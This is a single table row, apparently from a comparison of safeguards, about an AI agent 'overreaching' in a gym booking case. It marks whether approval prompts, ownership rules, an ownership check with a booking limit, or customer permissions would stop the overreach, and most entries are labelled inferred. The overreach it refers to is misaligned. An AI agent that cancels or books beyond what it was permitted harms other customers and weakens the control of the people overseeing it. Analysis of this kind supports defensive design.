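| Gym booking (overreaching) | Stopped, if the user had to approve the cancellation (inferred) | Stopped only if rules covered who owned the reservation (inferred) | Stopped by an ownership check and an enforced booking limit (inferred from the reported flaw) | Missed, because customers already had too much power (inferred) |
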